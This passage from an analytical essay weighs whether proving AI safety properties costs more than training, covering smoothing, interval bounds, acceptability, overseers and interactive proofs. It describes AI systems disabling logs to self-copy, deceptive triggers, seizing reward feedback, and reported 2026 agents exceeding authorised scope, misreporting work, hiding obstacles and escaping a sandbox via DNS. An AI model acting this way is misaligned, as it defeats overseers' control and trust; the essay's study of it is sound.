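Randomized smoothing keeps the network's design unchanged and moves most of the computation to run time. The program makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps most of the old cloud, so the vote can't change much. This limits how fast the vote can change even if the network itself has no such limit, so the verifier doesn't need to examine the weights.

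If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets at least a share p of the votes, the certified radius is σ × z(p), where z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, z is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The program can only estimate p from a sample. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used about 100,000 noisy copies per input in their 2019 paper on the method. If all 100,000 agree, we can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. If the program runs only 1,000 copies and all agree, p is at least 0.993 with the same confidence, and the radius is 1.2. Running a hundred times as many copies therefore increases the radius by little more than half.

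According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds to certify one image on a single graphics processor. If training took 10¹¹ queries, certifying a million answers at 100,000 queries each would take as much computation as training, and certifying a trillion would take a million times as much. At 99.9 per cent confidence, up to about 1,000 in every million attempted certificates could be wrong.

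Researchers have since reduced the number of queries, in some methods by using fewer noisy copies of easy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, and reports needing almost ten times less computation. The method also avoids training the network on noisy images, which smoothing often requires and which can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

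*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) goes further and replaces the certification samples with a single pass. In its main example, this reduces the total from 2,000 passes per input to 51. The guarantee is weaker because it limits the rate of wrong certificates on average over inputs, not for each input. An attacker who can choose the input may be able to find one with a wrong certificate.

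Smoothing is also less effective when every number in the input can change by up to a fixed amount. Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results for certified training with a leading smoothing method for this case. The smoothing method certified at most 52.0 per cent of images at 2/255 and 14.6 per cent at 8/255, while certified training reached 64.4 and 35.4 per cent.

### Provable networks exist, but someone has to find them

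Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that certified networks need not lose accuracy to loose bounds. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function as closely as we like and whose interval bounds are as close as we like to the best possible ones. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extended the result to many other activation functions, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) deals with the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

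So if a classifier with large enough margins exists for a task, an equally good one exists that interval arithmetic can verify in about two queries per box. But finding that network may take too much computation. The known constructions cover the input space with a grid of small bumps, so they face the same exponential growth as the grid count. The published version of the interval approximation paper added in 2022 that constructing such a network can be intractable.

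Interval bounds can't be perfect, either. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) considers ReLU networks that give the same output at several inputs. It proves that for some box strictly inside the region those inputs span, the interval bounds include that output even if the network can't produce it anywhere in that box.

The pairs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) in the earlier 40-input network are an example. Each computes |x|, which is 1 at both −1 and 1. On the range from −0.5 to 0.5, |x| is at most 0.5, but the interval upper bound is 1. A different network for |x| may give tighter bounds, but none can be exact on every range. This is compatible with the existence theorem, which guarantees bounds that are arbitrarily close to exact.

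Neither theorem determines how much accuracy must be lost when training with gradient descent. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods and found that all six failed on 2,350 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the methods had failed independently, they would have all failed on only about 35. This suggests that some images are intrinsically hard for these methods, and that switching from one method to another won't recover most of the lost accuracy.

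### Where each method puts the cost

All these certificates concern stability, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, and a confidently wrong network may be certifiably wrong for all nearby inputs too. A medical network that recommends a lethal dose for one scan can be certified if it recommends the same dose for every nearly identical scan. Certified accuracy excludes such cases only because researchers know the right answers for the test images, but nobody knows the right answers for new inputs at run time.

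The table shows how each method divides the computing time needed to prove stability. The training figures in the first two rows are based on the estimate that ordinary training takes 1.7 hours.

| Method | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Extra work per input | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training and interval check | about 2 times ordinary | CIFAR-10: 67%, down from 91% | about 2 queries | certain within the box |
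| SABR or MTL-IBP with a full verifier | about 4 to 6 times ordinary | CIFAR-10: 78–82%, down from 91% | about 50 seconds on average | certain within the box, if the search finishes |
| Lipschitz network | a few extra matrix multiplications per update | ImageNet: 57%, against nearly 80% for ordinary networks | almost none | certain within the radius |
| Randomized smoothing | often needs noisy training images | often lower, depending on the noise | up to about 100,000 queries | usually 99.9% confidence for each input |
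| Smoothing with a proxy certificate | as for smoothing, plus calibration | as for smoothing | about 50 queries | limited error rate on average over inputs |

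## Whether the safety properties people want are easy to satisfy

Proofs of stability are not enough to make a powerful AI system safe. Christiano's counterexample matters for safety only if some property that is enough to make a system safe is also easy to satisfy. He thought such a property might exist, because he wanted to rule out only some of the things that can go wrong.

### Malign and benign failures

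Suppose an AI system manages a company's servers. If an unfamiliar error message leads it to restart the wrong server, the failure is benign in Christiano's sense. If it switches off the logs so that staff won't notice it copying itself elsewhere, the failure is malign, because the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Benign failures can do great harm when the stakes are high or an attacker provokes them. Christiano compares them to security holes and human incompetence, and doubts that eliminating them in the worst case is necessary or possible.

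Christiano expects malign failures to be rarer because they take intelligence. Gradient descent builds abilities only in parts of a network that do something on the training examples, so the parts that would carry out a malign failure must already be active during training. He imagines aliens who test humans on mathematics problems. A person who solves the problems only for fear of being killed will pass every test, then act very differently after seeing a way to escape. The aliens could discover this if they could read the person's thoughts during the tests. A verifier might similarly be able to focus on what a network does with its training data, though Christiano warns that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

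The distinction does not always hold, either. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is an honest mistake, but the search then applies all the system's intelligence to the wrong goal. Christiano hoped to avoid this by aiming for corrigible systems, which let people correct them or switch them off, but he called this hope highly speculative.

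### Two conditions on acceptable behaviour

Evan Hubinger developed the idea further at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. His post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes from Christiano two conditions that a notion of acceptable behaviour should meet:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, people can be happy with it.
- Requiring a model always to behave acceptably doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

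A safety property can easily be simple to satisfy or prevent enough harm, if it doesn't have to do both. "Never print the word 'bomb'" adds almost no difficulty but prevents very little harm. "Always do what is best for humanity" would prevent enough harm, but satisfying it is harder than almost any task a developer might start with. Hubinger's candidates for something in between include corrigibility, non-deception and myopia (roughly, not planning for the long term). A system can make honest mistakes, or fail to do anything interesting, and still count as acceptable.

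In another forum discussion, a critic doubted that acceptability and a high average reward are enough. The critic wrote the combined goal as

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here π is the model's policy, o an observation, a the model's action, f a score for performance and c a score for catastrophe. The first term is an average over observations, and the second is the worst case. But the value of one action often depends on the others. If a model writes a program of 10,000 characters and has an independent 99.99 per cent chance of getting each one right, its average score is excellent and no single error is catastrophic, yet about 63 per cent of its programs contain at least one error.

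Christiano answered that the catastrophe term isn't meant to capture everything people value, and that predictability is a separate problem, just as skill at chess is. That is a fair defence, but it means that a proof of acceptability would leave much of ordinary reliability to other methods.

### A model that always refuses

A model that answers every request with "I can't help with that" is acceptable wherever refusing is safe, which would not include controlling a moving car. Proving that it is acceptable is trivial because its output never depends on the input. So some acceptable models take almost no work to verify, although this one is useless.

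A developer needs an acceptable model close to a useful one, and in one sense such a model often exists. If a useful model M behaves unacceptably on one request in a million, we can define M′ as the model that refuses those requests and otherwise answers as M does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward of M′ is at most 0.000001 below that of M.

But this only defines M′. To build it, the developer needs something that recognises every unacceptable answer. If those answers all contain one of ten forbidden commands, a few lines of code are enough. If recognising them requires a second network about as capable as M, the developer must train that network and prove that it never misses one. The small distance between M and M′ therefore doesn't make M′ easy to find or verify.

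A system doesn't have to recognise harmful answers as precisely if it also refuses in doubtful cases. How much usefulness this loses depends on how closely harmful answers resemble useful ones. Ziegler and colleagues tested this approach on a narrow requirement, that a language model's continuation of a story must not describe anyone getting injured. They could make their filter very strict without noticeably reducing the quality of the text, but it still didn't catch every injury. Adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a failure with a special tool, but only from 13 to 26 minutes.

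### Reasons to expect that acceptability is affordable

Christiano hopes that a model can keep a wide margin around anything catastrophic, meaning a failure that nobody could recover from even if it happened in the lab. For example, the model could avoid any action well suited to breaking the training process that would correct it, without having to learn exactly which actions would be catastrophic.

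Acceptability differs from the stability of image classifiers. Christiano guesses that a network needs more capacity to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly. A model can be acceptable even if it gives a wrong answer or none in difficult cases, so requiring acceptability may reduce accuracy less than certifying stability does.

*Chaining the evil genie* argues that many steps towards taking over the world play no part in ordinary work. An AI system doesn't need to disable the military to make paperclips, so a developer can penalise that step without holding back a law-abiding paperclip factory. The post also considers the objection that people will overlook some loophole, however long their list of constraints. Proving that a system obeys the list would not help with a loophole that the list omits. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem,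 but it blocks every useful action that nobody thought to include.

A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* writes that preventing a robot from deliberately murdering its owner is a sensible goal even for the worst case, but that it remains to be seen whether this is feasible.

### When useful and harmful work need the same abilities

The paperclip factory is a convenient example because its work has little in common with a military attack. In computer security, the useful and the harmful work are often the same. To repair a flaw in a hospital's software, a system has to find the flaw and may have to show that somebody could exploit it. The report is acceptable if the hospital's engineers asked for it but dangerous if a thief did. No requirement on the text alone can distinguish the two cases, and the only evidence of who is asking may be what the request claims.

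The critic who wrote down the combined goal made a related objection, that avoiding catastrophe can't be a separate, limited requirement added to an ambitious task. If people use an AI system to help prevent a nuclear war, for example, avoiding catastrophe is part of all the reasoning involved.

One response is to specify acceptable consequences instead of acceptable actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that human preferences are too complex to codify, so any such objective will be somewhat wrong. They accept that these errors have mostly been harmless so far and that developers can usually correct the objective. But they argue that once a system is capable enough, pursuing a fixed objective about consequences tends to end in catastrophe, and they prove this under certain conditions.

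Using human approval as the objective has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system can maximise a reward based on human feedback by taking control of the feedback instead of doing what people want. In a scenario Christiano describes, a system covertly gathers resources and arranges what the cameras show, so that the future looks better to its overseers than any real future could.

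These arguments apply less to a property that only forbids something, such as "send no data outside the building", because the system doesn't have to pursue it as a goal. But a more capable system can find more ways to do harm that the property doesn't forbid. A property that is adequate for today's systems may therefore be too weak for later ones, and its replacement may be harder to prove.

### Using a slow overseer as the specification

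If nobody can write down which outputs are acceptable, the developer might train a model to classify them. In Christiano's proposal, an overseer judges pairs of inputs and outputs, and a slow network O is trained to predict those judgments. The developer then tries to prove that O accepts M(x), the output of the fast network M, for every input x.

Christiano replied to Shah that a somewhat slower specification makes verification take only somewhat more computation. That is right if the number of checks stays the same, but a very slow overseer allows far fewer checks with the same computation. If each query to O takes a thousand times as much computation as a query to M, the computation for 10¹¹ queries to M is enough for only about 10⁸ queries to O.

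Christiano's reply doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, because such a verifier has to analyse O and M joined together. If M has 30 undecided ReLUs, there are at most about 10⁹ cases to examine. If O adds another 30, there can be 10¹⁸, even though a query to the joined network may take only twice as long as a query to M. The verifier may not need to examine them all, but at worst it slows down by far more than "somewhat".

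Any mistake O makes also carries over to the proof. If inputs are 1,000 bits long and O wrongly accepts M's output on one input in a billion, M can behave unacceptably on about 10²⁹² inputs without violating the specification. Shah had asked how limited access to an overseer could yield reliable verdicts on all possible inputs, and this is still the main difficulty.

Hubinger describes Christiano's example of a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has published these factors, so testers cannot supply them, but the model can recognise them with one multiplication. The overseer therefore never sees an example of the misbehaviour to judge.

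Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing an example of it. Hubinger then multiplies the probability that the situation will arise after deployment by the probability that the model would then behave unacceptably. If these are 10⁻³ and 0.9, the estimated risk is 9 × 10⁻⁴. The result is no longer a proof, because a stronger version of the model itself estimates both probabilities.

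Christiano would build a trustworthy overseer in stages. The first overseer might answer only a narrow range of questions, which makes a worst-case guarantee more feasible. He would then use verification to make a fast model equally reliable, have many copies of that model work together as a stronger overseer, and repeat the process. An error in the first stage could therefore affect all the later ones.

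### Four properties from easy to hard

The properties in this table run from the easiest to specify to the hardest.

| Property | Can anyone formalise it? | Does a random model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is "yes" or "no" | Yes, completely | No, but a mask gives it to any model |
| Every action is on a permission list | Yes, if the list describes actions exactly | Usually, because random output rarely forms a working command |
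| The model never helps anyone make a nerve agent | Only in part, because somebody must define "helps" | In practice, because gibberish helps nobody |
| The model never deceives anyone | Not in general | Yes, but only because it has nothing to conceal |

The random model is a poor guide to how difficult these properties are. It doesn't follow the output format, which is the easiest of the four properties to prove, but it never deceives, which is the hardest even to state. It satisfies the harder properties only because it is incompetent, which training is meant to change.

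**Output format.** If a model picks each of ten word-pieces at random from 50,000, and a format allows 100 of them at each position, the chance of a valid answer is (1/500)¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. A mask that blocks the disallowed word-pieces makes a valid answer certain, as it did for legal moves in Go. But a correctly formatted yes-or-no answer can still be disastrously wrong, so this property alone is far from adequate for safety.

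A filter can enforce a list of permitted actions without any proof about the network, but the list may not match what the user authorised. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy a folder, and the list might allow it to delete files there. If the agent deletes the only copy of a draft, it has obeyed the list but done something the user would have forbidden. A stricter rule, "never delete a file without a recorded yes from the user", is also easy to formalise, but the user would have to answer 500 questions if there were 500 files to delete.

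To rule out a named harm, a developer can formalise the property "a given classifier never flags the output", but the proof covers only what the classifier recognises. Somebody could split a request for help making a weapon into twenty chemistry questions, each of which a student might ask. Refusing them all would prevent the harm but make the model useless to the student.

A general specification of deception would have to cover what the model knew and what the reader will conclude, because a true statement can still deceive. For example, "All the tests I ran passed" can mislead a reader if the model skipped the tests it expected to fail. Narrower versions are easier. A short program can check whether a report lists every test marked as failed in the log. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly divides the problem, with one evaluation of deception in coding and another that involves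 a broken search tool.

### Evidence from OpenAI's models in 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

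A score of zero on a test is far from a guarantee. If we start by treating every violation rate as equally likely and then see n tests without a violation, Hubinger's formula gives a probability of m/(m + n + 1) for at least one violation in the next m uses. With 1,000 tests and a million uses, that probability is 99.9 per cent, even if the uses resemble the tests. The same model also did worse on other tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

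On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In some tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

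This is some evidence against the hope that requiring acceptable behaviour makes a hard problem only slightly harder, because the persistence that helps a model finish a difficult task can also lead it to exceed its limits. The evidence is weak because it concerns one company's training methods, and nobody has published a measure of how much less useful the stricter behaviour would make a model. Like KataGo's losses, it does not indicate how much computation a proof would take.

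An OpenAI agent in training was supposed to have no internet access, but Mint reports that on 20 September it exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. (This was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.) The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. "No outside connections" is far easier to formalise than "stay within what the user authorised", yet the software meant to enforce it had a gap. A proof about that software might have exposed the gap without anyone analysing the model's weights.

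OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a pause described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

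## What a general argument for or against the gap would have to show

The masked Go network is a counterexample to the claim that proof always takes more computation than training, because proving that it plays only legal moves takes no queries. But following the rules of Go doesn't make a powerful AI system safe, so someone who believes in the gap can still make the narrower claim that the gap holds for every property that matters for safety.

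A single example could also refute the narrower claim, but only if the property proved is enough to make the system safe. Defenders of the gap therefore need an argument that covers every adequate property, every model a developer might choose and every method of proof. Their opponents need to produce only one combination that works.

Both sides also need to agree on what counts as an adequate safety property before measuring how hard it is to prove. Otherwise defenders of the gap can dismiss every property that is easy to prove, and their opponents can settle for one that prevents very little harm. Hubinger's test is that people could be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward. The test is informal, but people can apply it without knowing how long a proof would take.

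### Requirements for a general gap

A general argument for the gap would have to meet five requirements:

1. It measures both costs in the same unit and fixes what each includes.
2. It covers every safety property that would be adequate.
3. It covers every method of proof, including methods that read the weights and the record of the training run.
4. It applies to models that a developer would choose, not only to the worst models of a given size.
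5. The ratio it predicts stays large as training itself grows more expensive.

The first requirement applies to T as well as V. A developer who trains ten times longer than necessary cuts the overhead ratio by a factor of ten without making the proof any easier. T should therefore be the least training that reaches a stated level of performance.

The training record matters because it can contain facts that are hard to recover from the finished weights, just as someone who multiplied two primes knows the factors, which are hard to recover from the product. But the record doesn't always help with a proof. It may show that a program picked the weights for their unusually high average output, but as the Alignment Research Center points out, there is no short proof that the average is so high. A sceptic could still rerun the training to check, which would take about as much computation as the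 original run.

The argument has to cover the developer's choices. Suppose a model approves a payment if the payment satisfies all of a bank's 1,000 rules, and the safety property is that the model never approves a payment to an account under sanctions. Checking whether the rules already guarantee this can be as hard as 3SAT, because the verifier has to determine whether any payment to such an account satisfies all the rules. But the developer can add one check that refuses every payment to an account on the sanctions list, and the proof becomes trivial. A hardness result for the original model doesn't stop a developer who can make this change from proving the system safe. A general argument would have to show that every such repair either fails to make the system safe or makes it much less useful.

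The last requirement rules out gaps that exist only for small models. If a proof takes 10¹⁵ operations regardless of how much training the model needed, the overhead ratio is 1,000 for a model trained with 10¹² operations but 0.00001 for one trained with 10²⁰.

### Where the known results fall short

The table compares four kinds of result with these requirements. The first three come from earlier sections. The fourth comes from cryptography, where researchers have proved under standard assumptions that some networks can contain defects that no efficient examiner can find.

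| Requirement | Query counting | NP-completeness | Certification gaps | Hidden defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit for both costs | Yes, queries | No, only growth with network size | No, the instances involve no training | No, only efficient or not |
| Every adequate property | No | No | No | No |
| Every method of proof | No, only methods that see outputs alone | Yes for the worst networks, if NP ≠ co-NP | All efficient methods, if the conjectures hold | Efficient methods without a trustworthy training record |
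| Models a developer would choose | Yes, if there are many inputs and little slack | No | No, the instances are random | No, somebody has to hide the defect |
| Ratio stays large as training grows | Only if the number of inputs grows too | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Query counting does better on the fourth requirement than one might expect, because a verifier that sees only outputs has to check the whole grid even if the model is well behaved. It fails the third requirement because developers can read their own model's weights.

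An NP-completeness result applies to verifiers that read the weights or the training record, but it doesn't show that anyone would want to train the networks that are hard to verify.

Certification gaps come closer to ordinary cases because they concern nearly every instance, not just the worst. But nobody trained those instances to do anything, and the developer in the proof can't change them.

The result about hidden defects is most worrying for a regulator or customer who receives a finished network from a company they don't trust. A developer who ran the training and kept a reliable record of it is in a better position, and can also choose a kind of network in which nobody knows how to hide such a defect.

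None of the four covers every adequate property, which is unsurprising because nobody has defined the set of such properties precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. Covering them all is probably the hardest of the five requirements to meet.

### Interactive proofs for machine learning

One branch of theory compares learning and checking directly. Shafer's lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026) describes a seller who offers a model for a million dollars and reports 80 per cent accuracy. A buyer can test that figure on their own data, but finding out whether 80 per cent is good is much harder, since another model might reach 95.

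Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this situation into a precise problem. Examples are pairs (x, y) from an unknown distribution, where the label y is 0 or 1. The error L(h) of a rule h is the probability that h(x) differs from y. The two parties agree on a class H of rules, and L(H) is the lowest error that rules in the class can achieve or approach. The seller, called the prover, proposes a rule and exchanges messages with the buyer, called the verifier. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

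- If the prover is honest, the verifier ends up with a rule whose error is at most L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the prover cheats, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier accepts a worse rule with probability at most δ.

Goldwasser and colleagues mainly count samples, meaning labelled examples. The number needed to learn a class of rules depends on its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer 1 above some threshold and 0 below it can label one point either way, but they can't label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0, so d = 1 for this class.

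If some rule in the class makes no errors, the verifier knows that L(H) is 0 and only has to measure the error of the proposed rule. About 15,000 samples are enough to measure it to within one percentage point with 90 per cent confidence, however complicated the class. The number of samples needed for learning grows with d, so there is no upper limit on how many times more samples learning can need than checking.

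Usually no rule is perfect, so the verifier also needs evidence about L(H). Suppose the rules predict that a borrower will repay a loan if their income meets some threshold. The prover points out that 5 per cent of all examples are people below £25,000 who repaid, and another 5 per cent are people at or above £25,000 who did not. Any threshold of £25,000 or more gets everyone in the first group wrong, and any lower threshold gets everyone in the second group wrong, so every threshold has an error of at least 5 per cent. A threshold of exactly £25,000 has an error of 10 per cent, which is at most twice the lowest possible error. The verifier can check both percentages with a modest sample and doesn't have to try other thresholds.

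Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules made of d thresholds, each for its own range of inputs. Learning such a rule takes at least about d samples. With the prover's help, the verifier needs only about √d samples to confirm that a rule's error is at most about twice the best possible.

The saving is possible because the verifier tests the prover's d claims as a whole instead of one by one. Suppose a prover claims that a million groups are equally common. If the claim is true, we would expect 5,000 random samples to contain about 12 pairs from the same group. If half the groups are empty and the others are twice as common, we would expect about 25. So 5,000 samples are enough to catch this lie, even though they include no examples from most groups.

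Checking isn't always easier than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of rules over about d² possible inputs, where each rule answers 1 on exactly half of them and 0 on the rest. If the right answer is always 1, the best rule is the one that answers 0 on the rarest inputs. The verifier has to learn a good deal about which inputs are rare, and this takes at least about d samples whatever the prover sends. Learning the class from scratch also takes about d samples, apart from logarithmic factors.

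Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that without assumptions about the data, the verifier always needs at least about √d/ε² samples. Learning takes about d/ε² samples, so verification can reduce the number by at most a factor of about √d. They came close to this limit for unions of intervals, which are rules that answer 1 on up to d separate stretches of a line. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, later reached it. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and treats ε as fixed in the rows where it doesn't appear.

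| Class of rules | Samples to learn | Samples to check with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that contains a perfect rule | at least d/ε | 1/ε² |
| d thresholds side by side | at least d | √d, for an error within a factor of two |
| Unions of d intervals | d/ε² | √d/ε² |
| The class built to resist checking | d | at least d |

Bun and colleagues also found a protocol for rules that output 1 inside any of k separate rectangles, or boxes in higher dimensions. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as k^(6/7), compared with k for learning. That number also includes logarithmic factors, so the saving may appear only when k is very large.

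### Which cost the theorems count

These figures look very favourable to verification, but they include only the verifier's share of the work. In the protocol by Mutreja and Shafer for unions of intervals, the verifier uses about √d/ε^2.5 samples, while the honest prover uses about d²/ε⁴. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and again without constants and logarithms, we get:

- about 1 million samples to learn a rule without any proof;
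- about 32,000 samples for the verifier;
- about 1 trillion samples for the prover.

The overhead ratio in samples is about 0.03 if V covers only checking, and about a million if it also covers finding the certificate. Nobody has shown that the prover needs that many samples, and Bun and colleagues suspect that efficient provers exist for their own protocols. But in their proofs the honest prover is given a full description of the data distribution, so their sample counts don't include the prover's work.

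A comparison that ignores the prover's resources can be meaningless. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* that if the honest prover may use unlimited resources, a fixed number of labelled examples is enough to verify any class of rules. They therefore concentrate on protocols in which the honest prover is efficient too. A fixed function determines all the labels in their setting, so the lower bound by Mutreja and Shafer, whose proof uses random labels, doesn't carry over directly.

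One of these protocols, for rules that depend on only k of their n yes-or-no inputs, bears on Shah's worry about complex environments. The verifier needs a number of random examples proportional to 2ᵏ, which is about 1,000 for k = 10, whether there are a hundred inputs or a million. Inputs that don't affect the best rule therefore don't increase the number of examples it needs, whereas in the grid count every input multiplied the number of queries. The protocol assumes that all combinations of input values are equally likely.

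The result also depends on whether we count samples or computing time. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, studied learning algorithms that query averages over the data one at a time, choosing each query based on the earlier answers. Gradient descent can take this form. The developer publishes the model with a certificate that lists the answers, and any user can check the list against their own data.

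For k questions, the number of samples the developer needs grows roughly as √k, because an algorithm that keeps reusing the same data starts to fit chance patterns in it. The number the user needs grows only as the logarithm of k, because the developer wrote the list before seeing the user's data. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, so the user needs roughly 70 times fewer samples, ignoring constants. But the user's computer still has to run the whole algorithm again, so the overhead ratio for checking is about 1 in computing time.

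Ngo and Kim also found a limit on what such protocols can save. In a large family of them, the number of queries a verifier must make to confirm near-optimal accuracy grows exponentially with √d. The limit doesn't apply to every verifier. Mutreja and Shafer's verifier for intervals examines individual samples instead of querying averages, and its running time is polynomial in the number of samples.

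### Why near-optimal accuracy is a special case

In this theory, a verifier never needs many more samples than a learner, because it can always ignore the prover and learn a rule itself. The overhead ratio for checking is therefore at most about 1, the opposite of what Shah expected. Learning a rule is enough because the verifier only has to confirm near-optimal average accuracy, which training achieves by definition in this setting. Training doesn't usually achieve safety on every input, so a verifier can't confirm that simply by repeating the training.

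A certificate with ε = 0.01 allows a model to make errors on one per cent more of the inputs than the best rule in the class, and those errors could all be catastrophic. To detect an excess error of one in a billion without assumptions about the data, the verifier would need at least about 10¹⁸√d samples, and it would still have no guarantee about any particular input.

The seller's co-operation matters too. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that most related work on checking an untrusted party's claims verifies that someone ran a particular learning algorithm, not how well a given opaque model performs. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a proof of correct execution doesn't show that the result is good, because the company may have used poor data or the algorithm may have worked badly. A safety developer could therefore prove that a training run followed its published procedure and still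 know little about what the model will do.

### Requirements for an argument against the gap

Showing that verification is affordable for powerful AI requires three things. The first is an adequate safety property. The second is a training method that keeps the model useful and makes it satisfy the property by a wide enough margin for the proof method to verify. The third is a certificate whose cost grows no faster than the cost of training.

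The examples so far meet some of these conditions, but none meets all three. Legality in Go isn't an adequate safety property. For the car near the cliff, "never go over the edge" may be adequate for avoiding the cliff, but the computation the shield needs multiplies with every further car it has to track. Lipschitz networks lose accuracy, and stability isn't enough for safety. The cubic proof for transformers that find the largest number kept a low overhead ratio as the lists grew, but it still allowed for many wrong answers.

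A developer might try to combine several easy properties into an adequate one. If ten separate proofs each take 1 per cent as much computation as training, the total overhead ratio is only 0.1. The developer would still need to argue that the ten properties together prevent every catastrophe, which depends on facts about the world as well as the network. In the payments example, the proof that the model never pays a listed account doesn't help if a criminal opens an account that isn't on the list.

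Success on one task would refute the claim that the gap holds for every adequate property, but it wouldn't show that verification is affordable in general. For example, a proof for a payments system would be of little use to a developer who wants to deploy a model that writes software, negotiates contracts and runs laboratory equipment.

### An experiment that would bear on the question

Researchers could learn more about the ratio by training models of several sizes on the same kind of task, proving the same property of each, and measuring the resources that training and proof take. The existing measurements don't quite do this, because the verification competition doesn't report training times, and Gross and colleagues lengthened the lists without changing the number of training examples.

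One possible task is to steer a simulated warehouse robot that delivers parcels. The property to prove could be that the network never commands a speed above 0.5 metres per second when a sensor reports an obstacle within one metre. During training, researchers would penalise any speed above 0.4 metres per second in that situation, to leave a margin. A simple filter could enforce this rule in a real warehouse, but the researchers would leave it out because they want to measure the cost of proofs about the network's weights.

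Researchers would need two series of networks. In the first, the robot always has ten sensors, and the deliveries get harder, with more destinations and more complicated routes. In the second, the deliveries stay the same and the number of sensors rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. The researchers would train each network until it completes 95 per cent of its deliveries on time, so that T measures what it takes to reach the same performance. They would then run the same verifier on all the networks, over every combination of sensor readings, and repeat the experiment with certified training.

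The comparison has to include failed verification attempts. If a search runs out of time, the compute it used should be plotted as a lower bound, because leaving it out would remove the hardest networks from the results. If the verifier finds that the property is false, V should include any retraining needed to make it true.

Suppose the results roughly follow V = c × Tˢ, where c and s are constants. Then the overhead ratio, V/T, is c × Tˢ⁻¹, and s is the slope of the line on a plot with logarithmic scales. The invented figures below start from a ratio of 10 for the smallest network.

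| Training operations | Ratio if s = 0.8 | Ratio if s = 1 | Ratio if s = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.6 | 10 | 160 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.6 | 10 | 630 |

Christiano's suggestion concerned harder behaviour with an easy property, which implies a slope below 1 in the first series. Shah's intuition concerned more complex environments, so it implies a slope above 1 in the second. Both could be right, since the two series change different things.

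A steep slope might reflect a poor verifier rather than a real barrier. Verifiers have become far faster on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks since 2017, so researchers would need to repeat the measurements as verifiers improve and check whether the slope falls or only the constant c does.

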